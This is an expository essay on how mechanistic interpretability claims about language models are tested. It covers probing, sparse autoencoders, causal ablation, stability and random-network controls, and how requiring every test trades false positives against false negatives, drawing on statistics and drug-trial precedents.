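# False Positives and False Negatives When Interpretability Claims Must Pass Several Tests

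## Four tests for a claimed structure, and two ways to judge it wrongly

Mechanistic interpretability is artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the parts and steps inside it. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Training adjusts the weights that produce them, but nobody chooses what the activations mean, so a researcher has to propose a meaning and then check it.

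Suppose a researcher makes the modest claim that a particular direction in a language model represents nouns. A list of several hundred activations is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and a direction in that space amounts to a weighted sum of the activations. The claim means at least that this sum is high for nouns and low for other words. To find such a direction, researchers usually fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label (here, the part of speech) from activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the concept-based route because it starts from a human concept and looks for a matching component.

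The opposite route, reverse engineering, first breaks the network into parts and then looks for their roles. Single neurons make poor parts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that turns the activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds it as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ plus a penalty that keeps $z$ sparse. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and a latent that is active mainly on nouns would be another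 candidate for the noun direction. The training objective has no term for nouns or for what the network does with $h$ afterwards.

Some larger claims are about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher says carries out a task, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural noun.

### The four tests

A property is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the network's activations on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the classifier. Testing on held-out data rules out the possibility that the label fits only the examples that suggested it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted linear probes to BERT, an older language model trained to fill in masked words. For masked words, the probe predicted the right part of speech, out of twelve, 84.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the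 most common class. Part of speech is therefore decodable from BERT's activations, but this doesn't show that BERT uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, and accuracy alone does not reveal which of them, if any, the network uses.

In a causal test, the researcher intervenes on activations to check whether the claimed structure affects the output. The test is meant to rule out information that is present but has no effect. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation from one run of the network with the activation from another run. Elazar and colleagues used a method related to ablation. They trained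 a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated both steps until no new classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common class. After they removed part of speech, BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words fell from 57.0% to 33.3%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 54.6%.

The evidence for the noun claim is weaker. When Elazar and colleagues removed only the distinction between nouns and all other words, accuracy fell by 1.19 points, compared with up to 0.92 for random removals. Removing the equivalent distinction for determiners (words such as "the") lowered accuracy by 5.94 points. A probe can easily decode part of speech, but removing the noun distinction alone affects this output hardly more than a random removal of similar size.

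Those random directions are a simple matched control, a comparison that resembles the tested intervention in size, site and fitting procedure but lacks the claimed content. The verdict can depend on how closely the control matches. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions that attributed a wrong answer to an expert, then looked for signs that the model's later explanation of its answer drew on that cue. In one model, a direction recovered the cue's identity very well ($R^2$ of 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry in all three seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). The claim would have passed this test if the random direction had been the only control. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76%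 of the effect.

In a stability test, the researcher checks whether the same structure recurs when the seed, the data sample or the context changes. The alternative explanation is that the structure is an accident of one run. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose running the method several times with different seeds and averaging the similarity between the results for every pair of runs. For SAEs, one can match the latents of two dictionaries by the angle between their directions. They also ask for stability under small changes of settings and under paraphrase of the input. Retraining the SAE with a new seed on the same network tests the method, whereas retraining the network tests whether a second network would learn the same structure. The noun claim as worded concerns only one network. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence also doesn't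 establish what a structure means. For example, a latent could appear in every run but track capitalised words rather than the claimed concept.

The untrained-network control repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the structure appears there too, training need not have produced it, because the architecture, the input text and the probe's own learning may be enough. Zhang and Bowman (2018) ran this comparison for part-of-speech tagging in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, using LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time. Probes reached about 94% accuracy on random-weight LSTMs and 96 to 97% on the best trained language models. The gap was much wider when the probes were fitted on only 1% of the labelled sentences. They then reached 79 to 80% at best on the random networks and nearly 95% on the trained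 ones, while assigning each word its most frequent tag scored 81.8%.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of labelled data memorises which neighbouring words go with which tag, and they found that untrained LSTMs did preserve the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained one. In the same year, *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reported very good probing results from an untrained sentence encoder, and traced part of them to the pretrained word vectors it took as input. SAEs have the same problem, since some interpretability scores are similar on random and trained networks. The evidence of learning is therefore how much better the trained network scores than the untrained one, and this margin depends on how much data the probe is given.

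### Features of the activations and features of the model

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later concluded that both were partly correct, and that they were not comparable because their methods differed. Some interpretability researchers also have a more principled worry about SAEs and any other method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation.

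A network's activations are a transformation of its input data. The data contain far more regularities than a finite network can exploit, and many of these regularities remain in the activations. A method that looks for a compact description of the activations will therefore tend to find features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure. It may miss the features of the model, which are the variables the network uses in its later computation.

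Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and processes them independently, but in the data the points $(x, y)$ always lie on a complicated curve. An analyst who studies the network's activations will find the curve and may think it meaningful, though no step of the computation depends on it.

In the second example, a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will assign one to each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time, whereas separate latents for colour and shape would need two. The sparsity penalty favours this compound description whether or not the network uses it, and adjusting the penalty would probably not help.

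In the third example, a layer of ten units approximates $x^2$. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters, the one given by the output weights, and it can't be identified from the hidden activations alone. In a large layer that runs thousands of such computations on overlapping sets of units, the other directions would be active on roughly the right inputs and could look quite interpretable.

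On this view, the noun direction might be a fact about English that persists in the activations because the network reads English. Tests of decodability and stability would not reveal this, since a regularity of the text appears in held-out data and in every run. The untrained-network control might reveal it, if random weights also preserve the regularity. The causal test addresses the question most directly, and defenders of SAEs replied that one can edit the feature and see whether the output changes as expected. The critics granted that this gives some signal, but asked how one would know the correct behaviour after an edit, or tell a true feature from a nearby direction. An edit can also have effects because the edited property is upstream of something the network did learn.

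Another reply is that the mismatch is real but doesn't matter much. On this view, knowing that a network represents "red" and "square" is useful even if the dictionary contains only "red square", and one can recover the finer structure by following the effects downstream. The critics answered that the same defence would cover raw neurons, which also contain everything in some combination, and that using downstream computation to find the right units is the job a decomposition should do. One commenter maintained that a single layer is still a good place to start because it holds all the information the network needs for its prediction. The critics conceded that their argument against activation-based work is not decisive, and added that the standard forms of methods that use several layers at once share some of the weaknesses.

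The examples show that the two kinds of feature can differ, but not how often this happens in real language models. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* offers a useful criterion, which is that true model features should be a property of the weights, recognisable without access to the full dataset. Toy networks meet this criterion, but whether SAE latents do is still an open question.

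### Two errors, each relative to a claim

A false positive means accepting a false claim about a network's structure, and a false negative means rejecting a true one. Both terms apply to claims rather than results, because one result can support several claims. The figures above show that a linear probe can read part of speech from BERT's activations. Accepting the further claim that BERT relies on the noun distinction to predict words, based only on the probe, would risk a false positive.

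Phrase boundaries in BERT illustrate both errors. When the input words were visible, Elazar and colleagues' probe detected the start of a phrase in the final layer with 85% accuracy, against a 59% baseline. Removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. The information is therefore readable at that layer, but there is no evidence that BERT uses it there. It would still be a mistake to conclude that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries anywhere, because removing the same information from some middle layers slightly reduced accuracy when the words were masked.

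Eftekharizadeh makes this caution a rule, under which a failed test supports only the verdict "not established". The failure means that one intervention, at one site and one strength, read on one output, produced no evidence. The information could still act through a different subspace, a nonlinear code or components outside the tested set. Ablation can also miss a feature the network normally uses if a redundant pathway compensates for its loss.

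A test can show that a claim is false only if the claim is narrow enough for the test to cover and the measurement is precise enough to rule out the claimed effect. For instance, a test could refute the claim "removing this direction from the last layer lowers accuracy by at least five points" if it ruled out a drop that large. General claims that a network uses a structure can seldom be shown false this way unless the network's mechanism is known in advance. Rejecting a true claim is still a false negative, but it does less damage if the researcher records "not established" and keeps looking than if they record "absent".

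### Who asks for which tests

No published proposal appears to require exactly these four tests together. The package is assembled from separate proposals, and their authors had different purposes.

Lan and colleagues come closest. Their example guidelines for auditing interpretability studies include held-out data, causal tests, several SAE training runs, and null baselines such as random models and scrambled labels. But they present these as remedies for separate pitfalls, not as conditions that every claim must meet. Barez and colleagues want results on five dimensions, including stability and causal validity, but their listed baselines (random directions, principal components, single neurons, and supervised probes) do not include an untrained network. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the type of claim. They require a feature description to predict activity on unseen examples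 and a claim about mechanism to be supported by interventions, with further controls before the evidence counts as strong.

Other papers argue that the causal test itself should be stricter. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) studies attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. It argues that even if a component is important to behaviour, decodable and reversible under ablation, a claim about its role is not justified until the component passes matched interventional tests. *Position* (2026) calls for disclosure of the assumptions under which an intervention identifies a cause.

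Lan and colleagues warn against treating their guidelines as a definitive checklist of correctness, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

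## How requiring every test changes the two error rates

When a researcher adds a test to a joint requirement, some claims that used to pass now fail, and no additional claims pass. False positives can therefore only become rarer and false negatives only more common. The size of each change depends on each test's sensitivity $s$ (the share of true claims that pass it) and false-pass rate $f$ (the share of false claims that pass it), and on whether the tests tend to be wrong about the same claims.

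### Independent tests

Suppose the tests are independent, meaning that a true claim's result on one test carries no information about its result on another, and likewise for false claims. The rates then multiply. A list of $k$ tests has a joint sensitivity $S$ and a joint false-pass rate $F$ of

$$S = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k, \qquad F = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k.$$

A hypothetical researcher has 100 claims, 20 of them true, and four tests that each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.2. After one test, 18 of the 20 true claims and 16 of the 80 false ones have passed, so almost half of the passing claims are false. In each further test, 90% of the remaining true claims pass, as do 20% of the remaining false ones.

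| Tests required | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.0 | 16.0 | 53% |
| Two | 16.2 | 3.2 | 84% |
| Three | 14.6 | 0.64 | 96% |
| Four | 13.1 | 0.13 | 99% |

These are averages, so 0.13 means about one false claim in every eight batches of 100. The second test loses 1.8 true claims and removes 12.8 false ones, which is a good bargain by almost any standard. The fourth loses about 1.5 and removes about 0.5, or roughly 2.8 true claims lost for each false one removed. With $T$ true and $N$ false claims at the start, the price of test number $j$ in true claims per false claim removed is

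$$\frac{T}{N}\cdot\frac{1-s}{1-f}\cdot\left(\frac{s}{f}\right)^{j-1}.$$

Here $s/f$ is 4.5, so the number of true claims rejected per false claim rejected is multiplied by 4.5 with each added test. A fifth test would reject almost 13 true claims for every false one. The ratio rises because the earlier tests have already rejected nearly all the false claims but kept most of the true ones. Better tests would reduce these losses, but each would need a sensitivity of about 0.974 to keep a joint sensitivity of 0.9 over four tests.

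### Dependent tests

Independence is a strong assumption for tests that a researcher runs on one network, often on the same activations. Without it the products no longer hold, but the single rates still limit the joint one:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; s_1 + \cdots + s_k - (k-1)\bigr) \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min(s_1, \ldots, s_k).$$

The upper limit holds because a claim that passes every test has passed the least sensitive one. For the lower limit, test $i$ misses a share $1 - s_i$ of the true claims. The joint rule misses the most true claims when no two tests miss the same one, and the share it misses is then the sum of the individual shares. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the expression on the left. The same limits apply to $F$, with $f$ in place of $s$.

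In the example, the four-test rule accepts between 12 and 18 true claims and between 0 and 16 false ones, depending on how the tests' results are related. The estimate of 13.1 true claims is therefore fairly safe, but the estimate of 0.13 false claims relies almost entirely on the assumption that the tests are independent.

The upper end of that range is easy to reach. Suppose a researcher claims that a direction represents people's names, when it tracks capital letters. The direction will predict names on held-out text, it may well recur across seeds, and editing it could change the next word. If every false claim that passes one test has a similar confound that lets it pass the others too, four tests accept 16 false claims, the same number as one test. The number of true claims accepted falls from 18 to 13.1. The extra tests therefore reduce the share of accepted claims that are true from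 53% to 45%.

Even a much rarer confound can make the figure in the table far too low. If 4 of the 80 false claims pass every test and the other 76 pass or fail each test independently (with the overall false-pass rate still at 0.2), about 4 false claims pass all four tests, roughly thirty times the figure in the table. Adding more tests with the same weakness can't bring the number below 4, so one test on lowercase names would probably help more.

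Claims that pass one test can also be less likely to pass another. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov gave two scores to 100 SAE latents from each layer of two sizes of the language model Gemma-2. The input score is high when the words that activate a latent match the words its direction points to in the model's vocabulary. The output score is high when amplifying the latent makes those vocabulary words more probable. Latents rarely scored high on both. One latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero, while one for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

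A rule that required both a high input score and a high output score would keep fewer latents than the product of the two pass rates suggests. This shortfall doesn't measure $S$, because nobody knew which latents corresponded to true claims. High input scores were also typical of early layers, and high output scores of late ones. An early latent could matter a great deal to the computation without directly promoting its own word, in which case its low output score reflects the choice of test more than the latent itself.

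The results of two tests can also look almost unrelated. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a score for selecting latents with the measured effect of steering (adding a latent's direction to the activations). The score and the effect had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of the cases with the largest scores, depending on which of four sets is used. At 50%, the sign of the score predicts the sign of the effect no better than chance. The comparison is only descriptive, but it is a reason not to assume that two respectable measures will pass the same latents.

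### True claims that one test rarely passes

The example also gave every true claim the same chance of passing. Distributed structure, which is spread over many units, may do much worse on some tests than on others. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.9 for decodability, 0.4 for the causal test, 0.3 for stability and 0.9 for the untrained-network control. With independent tests the joint sensitivity is

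$$0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.097,$$

so the joint rule rejects more than nine in ten true claims of this kind. Even the most favourable dependence could not lift the figure above 0.3. These sensitivities are hypothetical, but the mechanism behind a low one is real: Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three latents that a model could do without one at a time but not all together.

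Besides shortening the list of accepted claims, the joint rule can skew it toward local structure. Suppose 10 of the 20 true claims concern distributed structure and the other 10 concern local structure that passes each test with probability 0.9. The joint rule accepts about 1 of the former and 6.6 of the latter. Someone who took the accepted claims as a fair sample would conclude that nearly nine-tenths of the network's structure is local, when the true share is half.

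A mistake in one test can also cause a true claim to be rejected. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a steering test on a toy network whose true features were known in advance. The code always pushed a latent in the positive direction, but in one check the matching latent pointed the opposite way from the true feature. The push therefore drove the output into the negative range, which the network sets to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The feature was real and the match was correct, but if the claim had been required to pass every test, it would have been rejected regardless of its other results.

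### Product standards and the intersection-union test

Statisticians studied the requirement to pass every test long before interpretability researchers did. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) considers a buyer who needs an upholstery fabric to be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. The buyer tests each property at level $\alpha$, so a fabric that falls short of a standard has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of passing the test for it. The buyer accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because a fabric is good if it meets every standard (the intersection) and bad if it falls short of any of them (the union).

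Running many tests usually calls for a multiplicity correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test. The correction matters when passing any one test would be enough to support the claim, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The European guideline *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) gives the example of five independent tests, each with a 2.5% false positive rate, which together have a 12% chance of at least one false positive.

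Berger proved that the buyer doesn't need it. A bad fabric falls short of at least one standard. The buyer accepts it only if it passes every test, including the test for that standard, which it passes with probability at most $\alpha$. So the probability of accepting a bad fabric is also at most $\alpha$. The proof doesn't assume independence, which is useful because Berger's example has nine standards, and he thought a realistic joint model of the nine measurements would be very hard to write down.

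Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the limit of $\alpha$ is exact. The worst case is a fabric that just misses one standard and easily meets the others. *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) notes that, with two tests, a joint claim is false if both of its parts are false or if exactly one is. The table above, where four tests cut the false-pass rate from 0.2 to 0.0016, assumed that every part of a false claim is false, so each false claim needs four lucky passes. Berger's guarantee looks much weaker because it also covers claims with only one false part.

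Many false claims about networks are probably closer to Berger's worst case. One such claim is that BERT's final layer uses phrase boundaries, which can be decoded there but apparently go unused. If all 80 false claims in the example were wrong only about causal effect, and passed the other three tests as often as true claims do, the joint rule would admit 11.7 of them ($80 \times 0.2 \times 0.9^3$). The causal test alone would reject 64, and the other three tests would reject only about 4 more.

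### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

Drug regulators apply the same logic when a drug must improve several outcomes to count as effective. The US regulator, the FDA, calls these outcomes co-primary endpoints. Its *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a migraine drug that must increase both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom. Neither the FDA nor its European counterpart, EMEA, asks for a multiplicity correction in such trials. EMEA's reason is that the company cannot pick the most favourable result.

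Both regulators warn that requiring success on every endpoint increases false negatives. The FDA gives the example of a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints, which has only a 64% chance of detecting both. EMEA notes that in the worst case the false-negative rates add up, which corresponds to the lower limit on $S$ derived above. To compensate, the FDA suggests a larger trial, with about a 90% chance of detecting a real effect on each endpoint, and it advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

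That remedy only partly carries over to interpretability. More data will help if a test misses an effect because the measurement is noisy. But if an ablation shows no effect because other components compensate, repeating it on ten thousand more sentences will still show no effect, only with a smaller margin of error.

An alternative is to loosen each test. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) pointed out in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”* that two independent tests, each at a level of 0.025, let a useless drug through with a probability of only 0.000625. If the target for the whole trial is 0.025, each test could run at about 0.158, and the trial would detect many more effective drugs. The FDA rejects even a small relaxation, from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07, because it wants assurance about each endpoint separately.

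The two sides have different false positives in mind. The looser thresholds protect against approving a drug that does nothing. But the pain test doesn't protect against a drug that relieves pain and leaves the other symptom unchanged, and the chance of wrongly approving such a drug could approach 15.8%. Niehaus and colleagues accept that each endpoint needs a strict test if the aim is assurance about each one. An interpretability researcher who wants to loosen four tests because the product of their false positive rates is small would first have to show that false claims are usually false in every respect, and the evidence from probing suggests otherwise.

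### Accepting three passes out of four

A less drastic way to recover true claims is to forgive one failure. With independent tests and the original numbers, a rule that accepts any claim with at least three passes has a sensitivity of

$$0.9^4 + 4 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.948$$

and a false-pass rate of $0.2^4 + 4 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.027$. It accepts about 19.0 true claims and 2.2 false ones. That beats a joint requirement of two tests on both counts, and compared with a joint requirement of all four it gains 5.8 true claims for 2.0 more false ones. For the distributed structure above, it raises the sensitivity from under 10% to 49%.

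Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend a formal version of such rules for a different problem, deciding whether one language-processing algorithm beats another across many datasets. They consider requiring success on every dataset "often too restrictive", and test instead whether the algorithm is better on at least $u$ of $N$ datasets. Each dataset yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable if there were no real advantage. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the one in position $u$ by $N - u + 1$, and compares the result with $\alpha$.

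When three of four tests must pass, the multiplier is 2, so the third-smallest p-value must be below $\alpha/2$. When all four must pass, the multiplier is 1 and the largest p-value need only be below $\alpha$, which is Berger's rule. The threshold is stricter when one test may fail because, if only two of the four effects are real, either of the other two tests could provide the third pass by chance.

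This version works even when the test results depend on each other, whatever form the dependence takes. Dror and colleagues ran a simulation in which no effect was real but many of the test results were correlated. A method that assumes independence reported at least one effect in 23% of runs, when the intended limit was 5%. This version did so in 4.6% of runs.

A three-of-four rule supports a weaker conclusion, that at least three of the properties hold. A claim that is wrong only about causal effect, and passes each of the other three tests 90% of the time, passes this rule with probability 0.78, against 0.15 when all four tests are required. The rule therefore makes sense when the tests are imperfect signs of one fact, but little sense when each test checks a different part of the claim. Stable results, however many runs produce them, don't show that a network uses a direction.

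### Costs and base rates

When the tests are signs of one fact, the best rule depends on how common true claims are and on how bad each error is. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of claims that are true before any testing. With four independent tests of equal quality, the odds that a claim with $m$ passes is true are

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{s}{f}\right)^{m}\left(\frac{1-s}{1-f}\right)^{4-m}.$$

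Let $c$ be the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative. Accepting a claim risks the first loss and rejecting it risks the second, so accepting is better when the odds that the claim is true are greater than $c$. The example's sensitivities and false-pass rates give the following odds.

| Base rate | Odds after four passes | Odds after three passes | Odds after two passes |
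|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 103 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 410 | 11 | 0.3 |

At a base rate of 20%, a claim that has passed three tests and failed one has about a 74% chance of being true. Rejecting it makes sense only if a false positive is more than 2.8 times as bad as a false negative. Adding a fourth test to the first three also rejects 2.8 true claims for every false one, because the only additional claims it rejects are those with three passes and one failure.

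If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, requiring a claim to pass at least three of the four tests works best when the base rate of true claims is between about 8% and 76%. Below 8%, the researcher should require all four. A search through thousands of SAE latents for one that fits a rare concept may well fall below 8%, since most candidates will be wrong. A claim that several earlier experiments already support is much more likely to be true before testing, so one failed test should count less against it.

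The harm from each error varies just as widely. For a researcher choosing which leads to follow up, a false positive wastes a few days and a false negative may mean missing a real discovery, so $c$ could be well below 1. For a company that would rely on a claimed circuit to block dangerous requests, $c$ could be 50 or more, and at a base rate of 20% the claim would need to pass four tests. That threshold assumes the tests are independent. With the shared confound described earlier, four passes leave 13.1 true claims against 16 false ones, odds of about 0.8, so the company should not rely on the circuit however many of these tests it has passed.

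## The case for requiring every test

Requiring a claim to pass all four tests means rejecting some true claims, which is justified if each test also rejects false claims that the others would accept. The argument for the requirement is that each test does this by ruling out a different explanation of a positive result. If a researcher skips a test, the explanation it could have ruled out remains possible.

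Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework for grading claims about circuits, gives the example of an SAE latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The latent points in nearly the same direction as a noun probe and is most active on nouns, but nobody has yet run a causal test on it.

An ablation would show whether the network needs the latent, but it would reveal little about what the latent carries. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* points out that every computation passing through a bottleneck component needs it, but the component doesn't implement any of them in particular. A researcher with only an ablation result therefore still needs evidence about content, and decodability is the simplest kind.

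The untrained-network control is useful even after a claim has passed a causal test, because some causal tests also succeed on random networks. In an interchange intervention, a researcher guesses where a network stores some variable, such as whether the subject is plural, and swaps in the stored value from another sentence. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that change the output as the researcher predicted. The researcher often first fits a map to locate the variable. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if this map can take any nonlinear form, the score is close to perfect even on networks with random weights. A high score may then reflect the flexibility of the map.

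Researchers often leave such gaps open. For *Position*, Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its measurements needed to identify a cause. Many still presented ablation effects or similar scores as evidence for causal claims. Lin and Liu had chosen the ten papers deliberately, but a second audit of 30 papers, by two human coders, supported the same conclusion.

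### Dead salmon and random networks

The case for requiring every test is stronger when the search is large. Suppose a researcher compares 24,576 latents between two groups of prompts, and none of them really differs. About 1,229 will still pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level, and some of those will have labels that suggest a plausible explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a famous warning about this problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many small volumes of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where the signal predicted emotional situations.

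A network with random weights is interpretability's closest equivalent to a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. They also cite other researchers' findings that maps of which inputs matter to a network can look plausible even after its weights are randomised, and that exhaustive searches of small random networks have found several incompatible circuits for one behaviour.

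Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the false positive in the dead salmon study, but it wouldn't remove most of these false positives in interpretability. A BERT model with random weights still receives the words of the review, and those words reveal the sentiment. Méloux and colleagues attribute the problem to non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the available data equally well. For example, if a network has two pathways that can each produce a behaviour alone, a circuit containing either pathway will reproduce it, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between the two circuits.

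They therefore propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states three things: a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network (such as what it would output if some activation were zero), a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error $D$. An explanation $e$ then has an expected error of

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\bigr],$$

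where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts. The problem is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from harmless differences such as a rotation. When several explanations do equally well, the researcher should report the whole set.

For random networks in particular, the proposal yields a simple test (Shi and colleagues had proposed related ones for circuits). The researcher applies the same method to the trained network, which scores $T$, and to $B$ randomised copies, which score $T_1, \ldots, T_B$. The p-value is

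$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on trained models with probes on 20 random copies. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for part of speech passed only in the middle layers. For the language model Pythia-160m, the copies kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights elsewhere. Probes for the coordinates of places passed in the final layers.

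The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat every copy to pass at the 5% level. If one copy matches it, the p-value rises to 0.095. Even beating all 20 could not survive a correction for testing BERT's twelve layers. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers, which would be odd if training had added nothing.

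Méloux and colleagues regard the comparison with random networks as a very low bar. They don't propose a fixed list of tests, and they think the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. Their argument supports the main premise for requiring every test, which is that success on one measure is easy. It also implies a limit to that requirement, since two rival circuits could both pass every test.

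### Five tiers of evidence

Mechanistic Validity, published online in 2026 without a named author, is the closest thing to a working joint requirement. It applies to claims that a particular component of a model implements a particular computation, and it separates five kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether the claim is well defined, internal validity concerns the causal evidence, and external validity concerns how far the result extends. Measurement validity concerns whether the instruments are reliable, and interpretive validity concerns whether the wording of the claim fits the evidence. The verdict is one of five tiers, and the placements below come from its *Case Studies*.

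| Tier | Main evidence added at this tier | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a testable prediction and a measurement | SAE latents as units of computation; probing results |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more than ablating random components of the same number | Indirect-object circuit; greater-than circuit; copy suppression |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism suffices by itself, ablating it largely spares other behaviour, and the result replicates | None |
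| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears on new prompts or in another model size | Induction heads |
| Validated (within scope) | Every component explained, and a new quantitative prediction confirmed | Modular addition in a toy network |

Induction heads are attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face.

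To enter a tier, a claim must meet all of that tier's conditions. If it meets only some, it stays in its current tier, with the partial evidence on record. Under a second rule, the weakest-link rule, the weakest of the five kinds of validity caps the tier. A claim with excellent causal evidence but unreliable measurements therefore stays at Proposed. The rule uses the weakest kind rather than an average because strong evidence of one kind doesn't resolve doubts about another. For example, running ten more ablations doesn't address the concern that the score is noise.

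The best-studied circuit in a language model shows how demanding it is to require every test. In indirect-object identification, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out the task. The circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when every other head was set to its average activation. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* still places the claim in the second tier. The figure falls below 50% under other ablation methods, and it was reported without a confidence interval. Nobody had shown that removing the heads leaves other grammatical tasks intact, so the heads might serve grammar in general. Other researchers have since found circuits of different heads that do about as well.

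Assigning tiers takes a fair amount of judgement. *Verdicts* describes the greater-than circuit (which picks a later year to complete a date range) and copy suppression (heads that stop the model from wrongly repeating a word) as typical of the third tier, while *Case Studies* puts both in the second.

Mechanistic Validity does include an untrained-network control. Its *Criterion M3 (Baseline Separation)* requires an interchange score to be at least 0.10 above the higher of the scores for random vectors and an untrained model, so a score of 0.48 would fail if random vectors scored 0.44. But this criterion doesn't appear in the lists of evidence for the first four tiers. The indirect-object circuit passes it based on a comparison with random components, with no mention of an untrained model. Recurrence across seeds is also optional, because the third tier accepts replication across any two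 of prompt templates, ablation methods and seeds. A claim could apparently reach the fourth tier without passing these two of the four tests discussed here, although it would need evidence of sufficiency and specificity, which the four tests don't require.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a related joint standard that addresses search more directly. Researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data, then check it blind on held-out models. Only after that would they intervene, with controls, and move on to unfamiliar inputs. Because they would have to name the latent in advance, they couldn't search through 24,576 latents and pick the one that scored best by chance.

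### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers have made a similar argument about when a state inside a system represents something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws on work by the philosopher Harding that connects probing with information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. Such information is common, because almost everything correlates with something else. Harding therefore proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property for some input.

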